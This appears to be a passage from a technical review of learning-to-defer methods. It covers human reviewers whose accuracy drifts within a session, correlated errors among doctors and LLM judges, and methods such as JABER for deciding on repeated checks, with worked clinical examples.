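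They propose, but did not test, occasionally deferring a case just to see how the expert does. If the system did this with one scan in ten, it would lose 1.8 percentage points of accuracy while the lapse lasted. It might also take a long time to detect a recovery, because the doctor reads most scans correctly even during a lapse. If the odds are ten to one that the lapse is still going on, she has to read 11 deferred scans correctly in a row before deferring to her becomes worthwhile again, which takes about 110 scans in total. If her accuracy had fallen to 15%, three correct readings would be enough, which takes about 30 scans. Occasional deferral therefore detects recovery from severe lapses sooner than recovery from mild ones, and a short session may end before it detects either.

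A clinic could avoid the loss of accuracy by having the doctor read the exploratory scans but using the classifier's answers for them. It would still pay for her time and would need the correct diagnoses quickly.

For exploration, Mou and colleagues refer to Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*. That paper treats deferral as a bandit problem, in which a system learns the result only of the action it chose. If the system defers, it learns whether that expert was right. If it answers by itself, it learns only whether its answer was right. At each case the algorithm works as follows:

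1. It scores every possible label and every available expert.
2. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but with probability γ it picks one of the options at random.
3. It updates the scores, giving more weight to results from options it was unlikely to pick. A result that had a 2% chance of being observed counts 50 times.

In one version, γ is 50% for the first eight cases and then falls as t^(−1/3), to 10% by the thousandth case and 1% by the millionth. Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the total loss after T cases exceeds that of the best fixed rule by at most an amount proportional to T^(2/3), so the average excess per case shrinks towards zero.

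This guarantee is less helpful for a doctor who lapses and recovers. A fixed rule can respond to changes in its inputs, such as the time of day, but it can't follow a hidden lapse. A system could therefore match the best fixed rule and still miss her recovery. The shrinking γ also makes late recoveries slower to detect. A clinic would also need to change step 2, because choosing at random among all the options would sometimes report a random diagnosis. It could restrict the random choices to deferrals.

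Dang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts whose areas of knowledge gradually changed. The experts it chose remained highly accurate on the articles they received. In a test with human image labels, the algorithm got 65.2% of images right, compared with 61.5% for a method that deferred to a random expert whenever the classifier was less than 50% confident. That test added artificial errors to the labels, and the experts' skills did not change over time.

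A system can also explore without choosing experts at random. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that pays for experts' numerical forecasts and learns to correct them. An expert who always forecasts too high becomes useful once the system has learned the correction, but early mistakes can lead the system to avoid asking that expert. The paper's algorithm therefore gives a bonus to experts whose corrected forecasts might still prove good, given the limited data on them. The doctor would get such a bonus if she had read few scans, but the algorithm's guarantee assumes that the best correction follows a fixed formula, so it doesn't cover a hidden lapse in her accuracy.

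Exploration may be unnecessary if the system has other sources of information. In *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the system learns the true value after every forecast. It also has an archive of past forecasts from every expert. It learns from the archive how the experts' errors are correlated, so it can use one expert's forecast to update its estimates for the others. By contrast, a scan's correct diagnosis doesn't reveal whether a doctor who didn't read it is less accurate than usual that day.

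### Three crowd workers whose accuracy changed

For their main experiment, Mou and colleagues looked for real changes in accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten classes, such as cat and truck. The dataset preserves the order of their answers. The workers were right 94.9% of the time on average, but 18 of them were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their last 100 images than on their first 100. Nine of those 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks.

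If every worker had the average accuracy and made independent errors, chance would produce only one or two drops in accuracy that large. Less accurate workers' results vary more by chance, though, and a count of drops alone can't show whether large improvements were just as common. Harder images don't explain the drops, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

Mou and colleagues chose three of the 18 annotators. Annotator 454, who had failed the attention checks, was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy for around 20 images before recovering. Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

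CIFAR-10H has no human answers for the training images, so the researchers simulated them. They smoothed each annotator's record into a 50-step curve. At each step, a simulated expert gave the right answer with the probability on the curve and otherwise picked a class at random. One test used simulated answers on new images, and the other replayed the annotator's 200 real answers. The baseline was ordinary learning to defer, which has no information about time.

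| Images classified correctly | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated answers, no time information | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Simulated answers, one head per step | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Simulated answers, recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Real answers, no time information | 87.7% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Real answers, one head per step | 92.2% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
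| Real answers, recurrent network | 91.5% | 90.8% | 96.1% |

Both new versions deferred more when the expert was accurate and less when accuracy fell. With real answers, the recurrent network's gain was 3.8 percentage points for annotator 454 (95% interval 1.7 to 6.0) and 1.8 for annotator 1004 (0.5 to 3.3). For annotator 54, the difference was 0.8 points (−0.3 to 1.9), or fewer than two images in 200, so 200 answers were too few to tell whether there was any gain.

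Real answers are a harder test in one respect, because a real annotator makes more mistakes on difficult images, while the simulated one is equally accurate on all of them. But the researchers built each curve from the same 200 answers they later replayed, so the systems had already learned when annotator 1004's lapse would come. In practice, a system would have to learn the pattern from earlier sessions, and the next lapse might come at a different time. Each annotator's curve comes from one run of 200 images, so the experiment can't show whether these patterns repeat.

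### How little the feedback added

Mou and colleagues also ran the recurrent network without information about whether the expert's answers were right. With simulated answers, the network's accuracy fell by 0.36 percentage points for annotator 454, 0.03 for annotator 1004 and 0.05 for annotator 54. It kept between 89% and 98% of its advantage over the system without time information. Most of the gain therefore came from a time pattern the network had learned in training.

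This result was almost inevitable because the simulated expert's chance of being right depends only on the step, and the program draws each answer separately. Once the step is known, earlier mistakes don't help predict the next answer. The network doesn't receive the step as an input, so the small benefit for annotator 454 may come from using mistakes to estimate it. In real sessions feedback could help much more, as it did in the example of the doctor's bad session. FALCON's simulation would have been a better test of feedback because its fatigue curve varies between sessions.

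In one further test, the expert's accuracy departed from the pattern the systems had learned. It dropped by up to 15 percentage points for five images, at various places in the sequence, and the researchers did not retrain the systems. The table shows, in percentage points, each system's advantage over the one without time information during the deepest drops.

| | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
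| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One head per step | 2.80 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| Recurrent network with feedback | 2.43 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 1.85 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

Feedback helped more here than on the original curves, as Mou and colleagues emphasise. But the version with one head per step, which receives no feedback, did at least as well for every annotator. The drops may have been too small and too short to detect. A 15-point drop over five images produces less than one extra mistake on average, even if the expert sees all five.

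Delaying feedback reduced its benefit more than errors or missing records did. For annotator 454, the benefit was 0.36 points when feedback arrived immediately and 0.15 when it arrived only every ten steps. The benefit was 0.27 points when 30% of the records were wrong, and 0.25 when the system received only a quarter of them. This matters for a clinic, where confirming a diagnosis can take days.

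Relying on the learned pattern can also hurt performance. In another test, the researchers extended the sequences from 50 images to 60 and changed the expert's accuracy for the last ten. The version with one head per step reused its last head and still outperformed the system without time information in every case. The recurrent network did worse than that system for annotator 54 when accuracy dropped (by 1.58 points after a 10-point drop) and for annotator 1004 when accuracy improved.

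### Chest X-rays with amplified drift

The medical test used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings, such as fractures. CheXpert has no record of one radiologist's accuracy over time, so Mou and colleagues built an expert in three steps:

1. They took the time pattern from a 2021 study by Vosshenrich and colleagues of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists. It measured how similar each report was to the version a senior radiologist later approved. Similarity fell during the day, partly recovered around midday, and recovered less towards the end of the week.
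2. They stretched the pattern to run from 69.5% to 88.5% accuracy. These are the lowest and highest accuracies of three radiologists across five findings in CheXpert, so they describe differences between people and findings, not changes over time.
3. They amplified the drift, because it was still too small to change which cases the system should defer. They doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the changes within each day by six for general radiology and by three for the emergency department. They then limited the result to between 50% and 100%.

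For example, suppose average accuracy is 80% for the week and 82% on Monday, and the pattern gives 85% for early Monday. Amplification doubles the 2-point difference between Monday and the week and multiplies the 3-point difference between early Monday and Monday's average by 6. The result is 80 + 2 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 102%, which the limit reduces to 100%. If the pattern gives 78% for late Monday, the result is 80 + 4 − 24 = 60%, so amplification increases the difference between early and late Monday from 7 points to 40.

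The table shows the AUC, averaged over the 14 findings and all the time steps.

| | No time information | One head per step | Recurrent network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, separate model for each weekday | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| General, one model for the week | 79.1% | 83.5% | 83.0% |
| Emergency, separate model for each weekday | 77.4% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Emergency, one model for the week | 77.0% | 80.4% | 79.5% |

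The gains were largest for findings the classifier was bad at. When the simulated radiologist was most accurate, the new versions got close to 100% on three of them. Mou and colleagues describe the simulated radiologist as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform. The experiment shows that the method can follow very large changes. A clinic with drift of the original size would probably gain little, because that drift was too small to affect deferral.

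### Hate speech and three invented curves

The third test used the 24,783 hate speech tweets from Okati and colleagues' experiments, divided into sequences of ten. Mou and colleagues had no record of any one annotator's accuracy over a sequence, so they invented three accuracy curves. Each curve crosses the accuracy of the classifier alone, about 88%.

| Accuracy of the simulated expert | No time information | One head per step | Recurrent network |
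| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls steadily from 100% to 55% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Rises from 85% to 99%, then falls towards 60% | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Improves with practice from 65% to 94% | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The second curve has the same form as FALCON's. The third is a useful check because the right response is to defer more often late in the sequence, the opposite of the usual response to fatigue. All three curves change much faster than a real annotator is likely to, since a person's accuracy seldom goes from perfect to barely 50% in ten tweets.

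### Biases that depend on the previous case

In all three experiments, the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on the time step. Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may affect difficult cases more than easy ones. They also say a network given only past correctness may not fully capture anchoring or the gambler's fallacy.

A record of past correctness doesn't include the expert's answers. A doctor who has just correctly called a scan diseased has the same record as one who has just correctly called a scan healthy. If both commit the gambler's fallacy, the first is now more likely to miss disease and the second to raise a false alarm. The recurrent network could sometimes infer the previous answer, because its summary may include information about the previous image. But it would need training data from people who show carry-over, and the simulated experts don't show any. Mou and colleagues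 call for long-term records of real working sessions, though they warn that employers could also use records of correctness to monitor individual workers.

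## Asking several reviewers who make the same mistakes

A clinic that doubts one doctor's reading of a scan can ask other doctors to read it. This helps less if the doctors tend to misread the same scans.

Suppose 10% of scans are deceptive, perhaps because a faint bleed looks like a blood vessel. Each doctor misreads 55% of the deceptive scans and 5% of the others, so each doctor misreads 10% of all scans. The clinic doesn't know which scans are deceptive, so if one doctor misreads a scan, the next is more likely to misread it too. The correlation between two doctors' errors on the same scan is 0.25.

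| Doctors voting | Scans the majority misreads | If the doctors' errors were unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| 9 | 6.2% | 0.09% |

A very large panel would misread 10% of scans, the same share as a single doctor, because most of its members would misread each deceptive scan.

One doctor's errors on different scans cluster in time within a session, so a colleague whose bad days fall at other times can catch them. Doctors on a panel are likely to repeat each other's errors, because those errors cluster on the same scans. Either kind of correlation can occur without the other. In the example, each doctor's errors on different scans are independent once the scans are fixed, yet the majority vote is wrong more than twice as often as it would be if the doctors voted independently of each other.

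### Predicting votes that nobody has asked for

Correlation between doctors can also save work. If two doctors usually agree, a hospital can ask one and predict the other's answer. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that treats the majority vote of five radiologists as the right answer for each X-ray but can't afford five readings every time. The hospital also has a classifier that costs almost nothing to run. The paper's system requests readings from the radiologists one at a time and stops when it can predict the majority vote.

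For a choice between normal and abnormal, the model gives each doctor a hidden score for each X-ray, which is the log-odds that this doctor would call it abnormal. A score of 0 means an even chance, and a score of 2 means 88%. The classifier has a score too, and the system can see that one. Together, the scores for one X-ray form a list z, which the model treats as a draw from a joint normal distribution:

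z ~ N(μ, Σ).

The list μ holds the average scores, so a doctor who calls many X-rays abnormal has a high average. The matrix Σ describes how much each score varies and how strongly the scores move together. Each doctor's vote is random, and its probability depends on the doctor's score after an adjustment that makes all the votes more or less predictable.

The system learns μ and Σ from the votes it has received so far. It keeps 6,000 plausible versions of them instead of a single estimate, to reflect how uncertain they are when there are few votes. Five doctors and a classifier have 15 correlations between them if there are two labels. With ten labels, each doctor needs nine scores, as does the classifier, and the number of correlations rises to 1,431. Kelly and colleagues therefore tested the method only with few labels and few experts.

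When some doctors have voted on an X-ray, the system predicts the majority by simulation:

1. It takes one version of μ and Σ and draws a score for every doctor, given the classifier's score.
2. It draws a vote for each doctor it hasn't asked and works out the majority.
3. It weights this result by the probability that the drawn scores would have produced the votes it has actually received.
4. It repeats this for the other versions and adds up the weights for each possible majority.

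Suppose there are only two draws, both equally likely. In the first, doctors A and B each have a 90% chance of saying "abnormal", and in the second, each has a 30% chance. Before anyone votes, the chance that B will say "abnormal" is 60%. If A says "abnormal", the first draw becomes three times as likely as the second, so their probabilities are now 75% and 25%. The forecast for B rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 75%. If B's chance had been 60% in both draws, A's vote would not have changed the forecast for B.

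### Choosing whom to ask next

To choose the next doctor, the system takes each one not yet consulted and, for every answer that doctor could give, recalculates the probabilities for the majority and their entropy. Entropy measures the remaining uncertainty and is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. The system selects the doctor whose answer would leave the lowest entropy on average.

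Suppose there are three doctors, and A has said "abnormal". B will say the same with probability 90% and C with probability 50%, independently of each other. The majority will be "normal" only if B and C both say "normal", which has a 5% chance, so the entropy of the majority vote is 0.29 bits. If the system asks B, there is a 90% chance that B's answer decides the majority and a 10% chance that C's answer is also needed, which leaves 0.10 bits on average. Asking C leaves 0.23 bits on average. The system therefore asks B, who will probably agree with A.

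Asking a doctor who usually agrees with A makes sense when the aim is to predict the majority, because a second "abnormal" would make a majority. It could be the wrong choice if the aim is the correct diagnosis, since that doctor may also share A's mistakes.

The system stops asking when the estimated chance of predicting the wrong majority falls below a set limit. Kelly and colleagues tested it on four sets of images:

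| Dataset | Experts | Accuracy of each expert | Accuracy of the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-Ray | 5 radiologists | 84–93% | 86% |
| Chaoyang (colon tissue) | 3 pathologists | 82–99% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 3 simulated | 90–94% | 92% |
| ImageNet-16H (photographs) | 3 simulated | 92–93% | 86% |

Each simulated expert was built by combining many people's answers so that it was weak on one of three broad classes. Each test used 250 images and was run 12 times, with different images or a different order.

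The system needed an average of 2.55 votes per chest X-ray and 1.58 per colon image to predict every majority correctly. The better of two alternatives needed 3.16 and 1.82, so the system used 19% and 13% fewer votes. Without predictions, establishing a majority takes at least three matching votes out of five, or two out of three. On the photographs, neither alternative predicted every majority correctly.

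Some of these savings may not come from the correlations. The better alternative treats experts as interchangeable when it makes predictions, so part of the advantage could come from modeling how each expert votes. One of the pathologists, for example, was right 99% of the time. A fairer baseline would have been the same model with the correlations between experts set to zero.

"Error" in these experiments means wrongly predicting the majority's answer. If all five radiologists miss a fracture and the system predicts "normal", the prediction counts as correct. Shared mistakes also make the panel easier to predict, so the system may stop asking radiologists sooner on those X-rays. The system can also predict the majority's answer without asking anyone, and Kelly and colleagues warn against relying on it where a person must take part in the decision.

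The model also treats the images as independent draws with the same μ and Σ. If a doctor has a bad afternoon, the model therefore treats the resulting mistakes as unexplained errors. In one experiment with 250 images, the images became noisier halfway through, and the system learned only from the most recent 50. It immediately asked for more votes and still predicted every majority correctly. A window like this could follow a slow change in a doctor's accuracy, but a session of 20 scans would end before the window filled.

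### Nine language models and about two votes

Some of the best measurements of shared mistakes come from panels of language models, because a researcher can have every model judge every item. Kohli asked nine models from seven families to say whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

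The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for effective sample size gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18, so the nine votes are worth about as much as two independent ones. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Their individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the product of the nine rates is 0.000039. If their errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on about 0.04 items and right on 29, but they were all right on 290.

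Hard items explain little of this correlation, at least if people's disagreement is a good measure of difficulty. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The models may still share difficulties that people don't have, much as the same scans mislead the doctors.

The nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers, or 9%, were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the share would be below 0.2%. Some of these mistakes are debatable, though. Of the 51 items that every model got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

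The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote among independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Across four datasets, combining the votes with the Dawid-Skene model or weighting them by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap.

By the same measure, ten people would count as about 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of only 0.08. But this estimate draws each item's ten answers from the pool of 100 as if people were interchangeable, so it can't detect a correlation between two particular people, such as radiologists who trained together.

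### More independent votes or better judges

A panel can be useful even when its number of effective votes is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri et al., 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product information in an online shop. The error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the majority was more accurate than any single judge. It matched the final labels 95.0% of the time. This figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the majority agreed with them.

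Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they have more of those mistakes in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had several panels choose the better response in each of the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
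| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All 11 of these models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes was the most accurate. Effective votes measure how precisely a panel's average is known, and having more of them doesn't make up for weak judges. The table also shows that using different companies' models doesn't guarantee independent errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

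Counting correlated votes as independent can also change a study's conclusion. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each voted on the same 100 pairs of responses. The votes showed a statistically significant preference for one kind of response when treated as 1,000 separate observations (z = 2.03), but not when treated as 100 pairs (z = 1.52).

Assuming independence can even reverse the best answer on a single item. Suppose two judges who are right 70% of the time always give the same answer, and a third, independent of them, is right 80% of the time. The two say a scan is diseased, the third says it is healthy, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If all three were independent, the odds in favour of disease would be (7/3)² to 4, a probability of 58%. But the second judge's answer adds no information to the first's, so the correct odds are 7/3 to 4, a probability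 of 37%.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) corrects for this with a term for each pair of judges that makes agreement between them more or less likely. If the pair terms are the same for diseased and healthy scans, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap. If the terms differ, agreement is itself evidence about whether a scan is diseased. It could be, for example, that judges agree closely on diseased scans and often disagree on healthy ones. Like the hospital model, this one assumes that the items are independent of each other.

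### How repeated checks create false confidence

These methods combine votes or predict missing ones. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, start with an item that already has a label and ask whether another check is worth its cost. Their method, also called JABER, has five options:

- **Accept** the current label.
- **Inspect:** ask another reviewer whether the label is right.
- **Relabel:** get a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ.
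- **Arbitrate:** pay for a more reliable final judgment.
- **Leave the item unresolved**, at a fixed penalty.

JABER tracks two unknowns together, namely whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is affecting the reviewers. The bias might be a misleading note that everyone reads, or a preference for longer answers. Yang and colleagues assume that it stays the same during all the checks on one item. For a bias that favours the current label, the log-odds that a reviewer supports the label are

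(w if the label is correct, −w if it is wrong) + (d if the bias is active).

Here w measures how well reviewers can tell correct labels from wrong ones, and d is the strength of the bias. Suppose that, without bias, reviewers support correct labels 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, and that d = 2w. When the bias is active, they support wrong labels 80% of the time and correct ones 98.5% of the time. Before any checks, the label has a 60% chance of being correct, and the bias has a 30% chance of being active.

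Now suppose that the label is in fact wrong and the bias is active. About four in five reviewers will support it.

| Reviewers who support the label | Chance that it is correct, ignoring the bias | Chance that it is correct, allowing for the bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None asked yet | 60% | 60% |
| 4 of 5 | 99.0% | 78% |
| 8 of 10 | 99.98% | 78% |

A calculation that ignores the bias multiplies the odds by 4 for each reviewer who supports the label and divides them by 4 for each who doesn't. The odds start at 1.5 to 1, so four supporters and one opponent raise them to 1.5 × 4³ = 96 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that when the bias is active and d is larger than w, the probability this calculation assigns to the wrong label approaches 1 as reviewers are added, because most of them support that label.

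The calculation that allows for the bias stops near 78% because two explanations fit the answers equally well. Either the label is correct and there is no bias, which started at a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or the label is wrong and the bias is active, which started at 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Both predict 80% support, so the odds stay at 0.42 to 0.12, and 0.42 / 0.54 is 78%. If d is only close to 2w, more checks can separate the two explanations, but slowly.

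Relabelling can do better than inspection. Suppose the new label comes from a reviewer who hasn't seen the misleading note and is right 90% of the time. If it agrees with the current label, the chance that the current label is correct rises from 78% to 97%. If the two labels differ, the chance falls to 28%. Relabelling helps here only because the bias affects it less than it affects inspection.

JABER must store the two unknowns in one table because information about one changes the probability of the other. After the ten checks, the label has a 78% chance of being correct, and the bias has a 23% chance of being active. Multiplying the separate probabilities, as a simpler method might, gives a 17% chance that the label is wrong and there is no bias. In the full table, that chance is almost zero. The simpler method would therefore request more inspections, which are good at detecting wrong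 labels when there is no bias.

To choose an action, JABER works backwards from the last permitted step. It adds the price of each check to the expected penalties for wrong or unresolved labels and picks the action with the lowest total. Inspection and relabelling each have two possible outcomes, so the number of branches can grow fourfold with every step. Yang and colleagues allowed at most six steps in their main simulations.

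### Mostly simulated gains

Yang and colleagues compared JABER with the method that stores the two probabilities separately and with a version that plans only one check ahead. When the cost assigned to mistakes was high, JABER's total cost was on average 4.65% lower than with separate probabilities and 10.05% lower than with one-step planning. Both figures come from simulations in which a program generated the reviewers' answers from JABER's own equations. When the cost assigned to mistakes was lower, the advantage over one-step planning was 3.40%.

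A further test used real language models to check 40 factual claims, but the researchers created the bias themselves. They gave 32 claims a correct starting label and eight a wrong one, and wrote a potentially misleading background note for each. The models used for inspection and relabelling were given the note, while the arbitration model looked up the evidence itself. JABER and both of its rivals corrected every wrong label. JABER cost 2.67% less than the method with separate probabilities, because it made 36 inspections instead of 58, and 16.99% less than one-step planning. A method that ignored the bias left one claim with a wrong label.

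The advantage depended on the prices. JABER did no better than the best sequence of checks fixed in advance, and when the researchers reduced the penalties, it cost 19% more than the method with separate probabilities. In a test on health questions with 60 combinations of prices, JABER cost less than that method in 18, the same in 33 and more in 9.

Existing records of model judgments show that repeated checks can be nearly worthless even without a planted bias. On difficult items from the LLMBar dataset, later judges supported correct first choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5% of the time. If a choice had an 80% chance of being correct, one more judge's support would therefore leave that chance at about 80%. Only 18 of the first choices were wrong, so the true difference could be much larger. In a dataset on following instructions, the first check supported correct labels 11 percentage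 points more often than wrong ones, but the second supported wrong labels more often by about the same amount.

### Asking the same doctor again

A shift shared by a doctor's grades in one session works like JABER's persistent bias. If she has misread the grading instructions, she will probably repeat the error when she grades the same scan again that afternoon. JABER wouldn't use her other scans to detect this, though, because it starts over with each item.

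The doctor in the earlier example misreads 5% of scans in a good session and 45% in a bad one, and one session in five is bad. The clinic has her read each scan twice and accepts the diagnosis if the readings agree. If she does both readings in the same session, she makes the same mistake twice on 4.25% of scans, and 5.2% of the accepted diagnoses are wrong. If she does them in separate sessions of unrelated quality, only 2.2% are wrong. Having a second doctor with the same error rates and unrelated bad days do the second reading would also reduce the error rate among accepted diagnoses to 2.2%.

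These figures assume that her two readings have nothing in common except the session. In practice, she may remember her first answer or misread the scan in the same way each time. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, and averaging different people's estimates improved it more. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, people were much more accurate but gave almost the same estimate every time, so only averaging across people still helped. An experienced doctor may also give almost the same reading each time, even when it is wrong.

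Asking the same person again sometimes works. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* found that combining several decisions by the same observer improved the matching of unfamiliar faces. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people the same general knowledge questions twice. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later.

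A clinic that wants a second reading should therefore get it from another doctor, or at least from the same doctor on another day. Neither will reliably catch errors on scans that most doctors misread. Those cases need a different kind of evidence, such as another type of scan.

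## An outsourcing problem rewritten for reviewers who work in sessions

In the original outsourcing problem, De and colleagues choose only which cases to give to a person, and that person's total error is the sum of a fixed error for each case. If accuracy depends on the session, a clinic that can ask another doctor, or the same doctor on another day, must also decide who reads each case and what that person reads before it.

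### Lists in place of a set

Suppose the clinic gives each reviewer an ordered list of cases for one session. No case is on two lists, and the classifier decides every case that is on none. Write ℓ(i) for the classifier's expected error on case i, and cⱼ(i | h) for reviewer j's expected error on case i after reading the cases h earlier in the session. The task is to choose the lists that minimise

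Σ over unlisted cases ℓ(i) + Σ over reviewers j Σ over positions t cⱼ(iₜ | i₁, …, iₜ₋₁),

where iₜ is the case in position t on that reviewer's list. The total number of listed cases has a limit, and each list may have its own.

Because the clinic writes the lists before anyone starts, h contains only cases, and cⱼ(i | h) is an average over good and bad sessions. A system that assigns cases one at a time can add the reviewer's past answers to h. It then needs a policy like those that Zhang and colleagues and Mou and colleagues train, instead of lists.

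Nobody could estimate a separate error for every history, but each of these assumptions makes the problem manageable:

| Assumption | Total human error | What the clinic still has to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier cases have no effect, and all reviewers are equally good | Σ c(i) | Which cases to send |
| Earlier cases have no effect, but reviewers differ | Σ cⱼ(i) | Which cases to send, and to whom |
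| Each session contains one case | Σ cⱼ(i) | Which cases to send, and to whom |
| One reviewer, and only the number of earlier cases matters, equally for every case | Σ c(i) + F(m) | Which cases to send, and how many |

The first row is the original sum, which holds despite good and bad days if nobody can predict them.

In the last row, F(m) is the extra error that a session of m cases produces. It depends only on m, so minimizing the original sum still gives the best m cases to send. The clinic can solve the original problem once for each possible m, add F(m) to each result and choose the option with the lowest total.

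### When the algorithm changes the mix of cases

None of these rows covers a reviewer who reacts to the mix of deferred cases, and deferral rules can make that mix very uneven. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three standard deferral methods on chest X-rays, of which only 3.2% showed a collapsed lung. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred about 10% of all X-rays but between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In a set of hate speech tweets, making one class rare in the training data raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%.

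Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people each sort 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some received an even mix, and others mostly one class. Those with the uneven mix were less accurate on the class they saw most, whichever it was. An exploratory analysis suggests that they expected a more even mix and changed some correct answers to fit it.

The participants were not experts, but the result directly challenges the assumption that c(x, y) is fixed. A clinic that measures a doctor's error on randomly chosen scans may underestimate her error on the scans the algorithm sends her. It could measure her error again on scans with the new mix, or add some scans of the rarer class, but both require extra readings.

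### Six cases and a reviewer who tires

Suppose the classifier's expected errors on six cases are 0.50, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.10. A reviewer's expected error is 0.10, plus 0.04 for each case she has already judged in the session. The clinic may send out at most five cases.

An algorithm that assumes independence and a fixed reviewer error of 0.10 sends the first five to the reviewer, because the classifier's error is above 0.10 on each of them. It predicts a total of 0.60 errors, with 5 × 0.10 from the reviewer and 0.10 from the classifier. The reviewer's actual expected errors on these five are 0.10, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.26.

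| Plan | Reviewers' errors | Classifier's errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five to one reviewer, predicted | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Five to one reviewer, actual | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Four to one reviewer | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Three to one reviewer | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Three to one reviewer, two to another | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

Sending four cases is the best plan with one reviewer, but it saves only 0.04 errors. A second reviewer who starts fresh saves 0.24. The prediction of 0.60 would be correct if five reviewers each read one case.

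Measuring the reviewer more carefully would not lead the simple algorithm to the right plan. If the clinic had checked her answers in earlier sessions of five, it would have found an average error of 0.18. The algorithm would then predict the total of 1.00 correctly but would still send five cases, because the classifier's error on the fifth is 0.22, which is higher than 0.18. The choice should instead depend on the error that a fifth case adds, which is 0.26. All of that is error on the case itself if she reads it last, whereas if she reads it first, her error on it is 0.10 and her error on each of the four cases after it rises by 0.04.

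The order of the five cases makes no difference here, because whichever case comes fifth will have an error of 0.26. Order would matter if tiredness affected some cases more than others. Suppose each earlier case adds 0.08 to the error on scan 1, 0.06 on scan 2, 0.04 on scan 3, 0.02 on scan 4 and nothing on scan 5. The average is still 0.04. Reading the scans from most to least sensitive gives 0.80 errors in total, including the classifier's, and the reverse order gives 1.20.

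Scans may also differ in how much they tire the reviewer. She should then read sensitive scans early and tiring scans late, but a difficult scan may be both. Suppose the harm from reading one scan before another is the first scan's tiringness multiplied by the second's sensitivity. The best order is then by the ratio of sensitivity to tiringness, highest first, because swapping two neighbouring scans to fit this order never increases the total harm.

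Order also matters if there is carry-over or if some mistakes are worse than others. A clinic that considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm should put the scans most likely to show cancer early in the session, before the reviewer tires, even though the expected number of mistakes stays the same.

### Estimating the model from session logs

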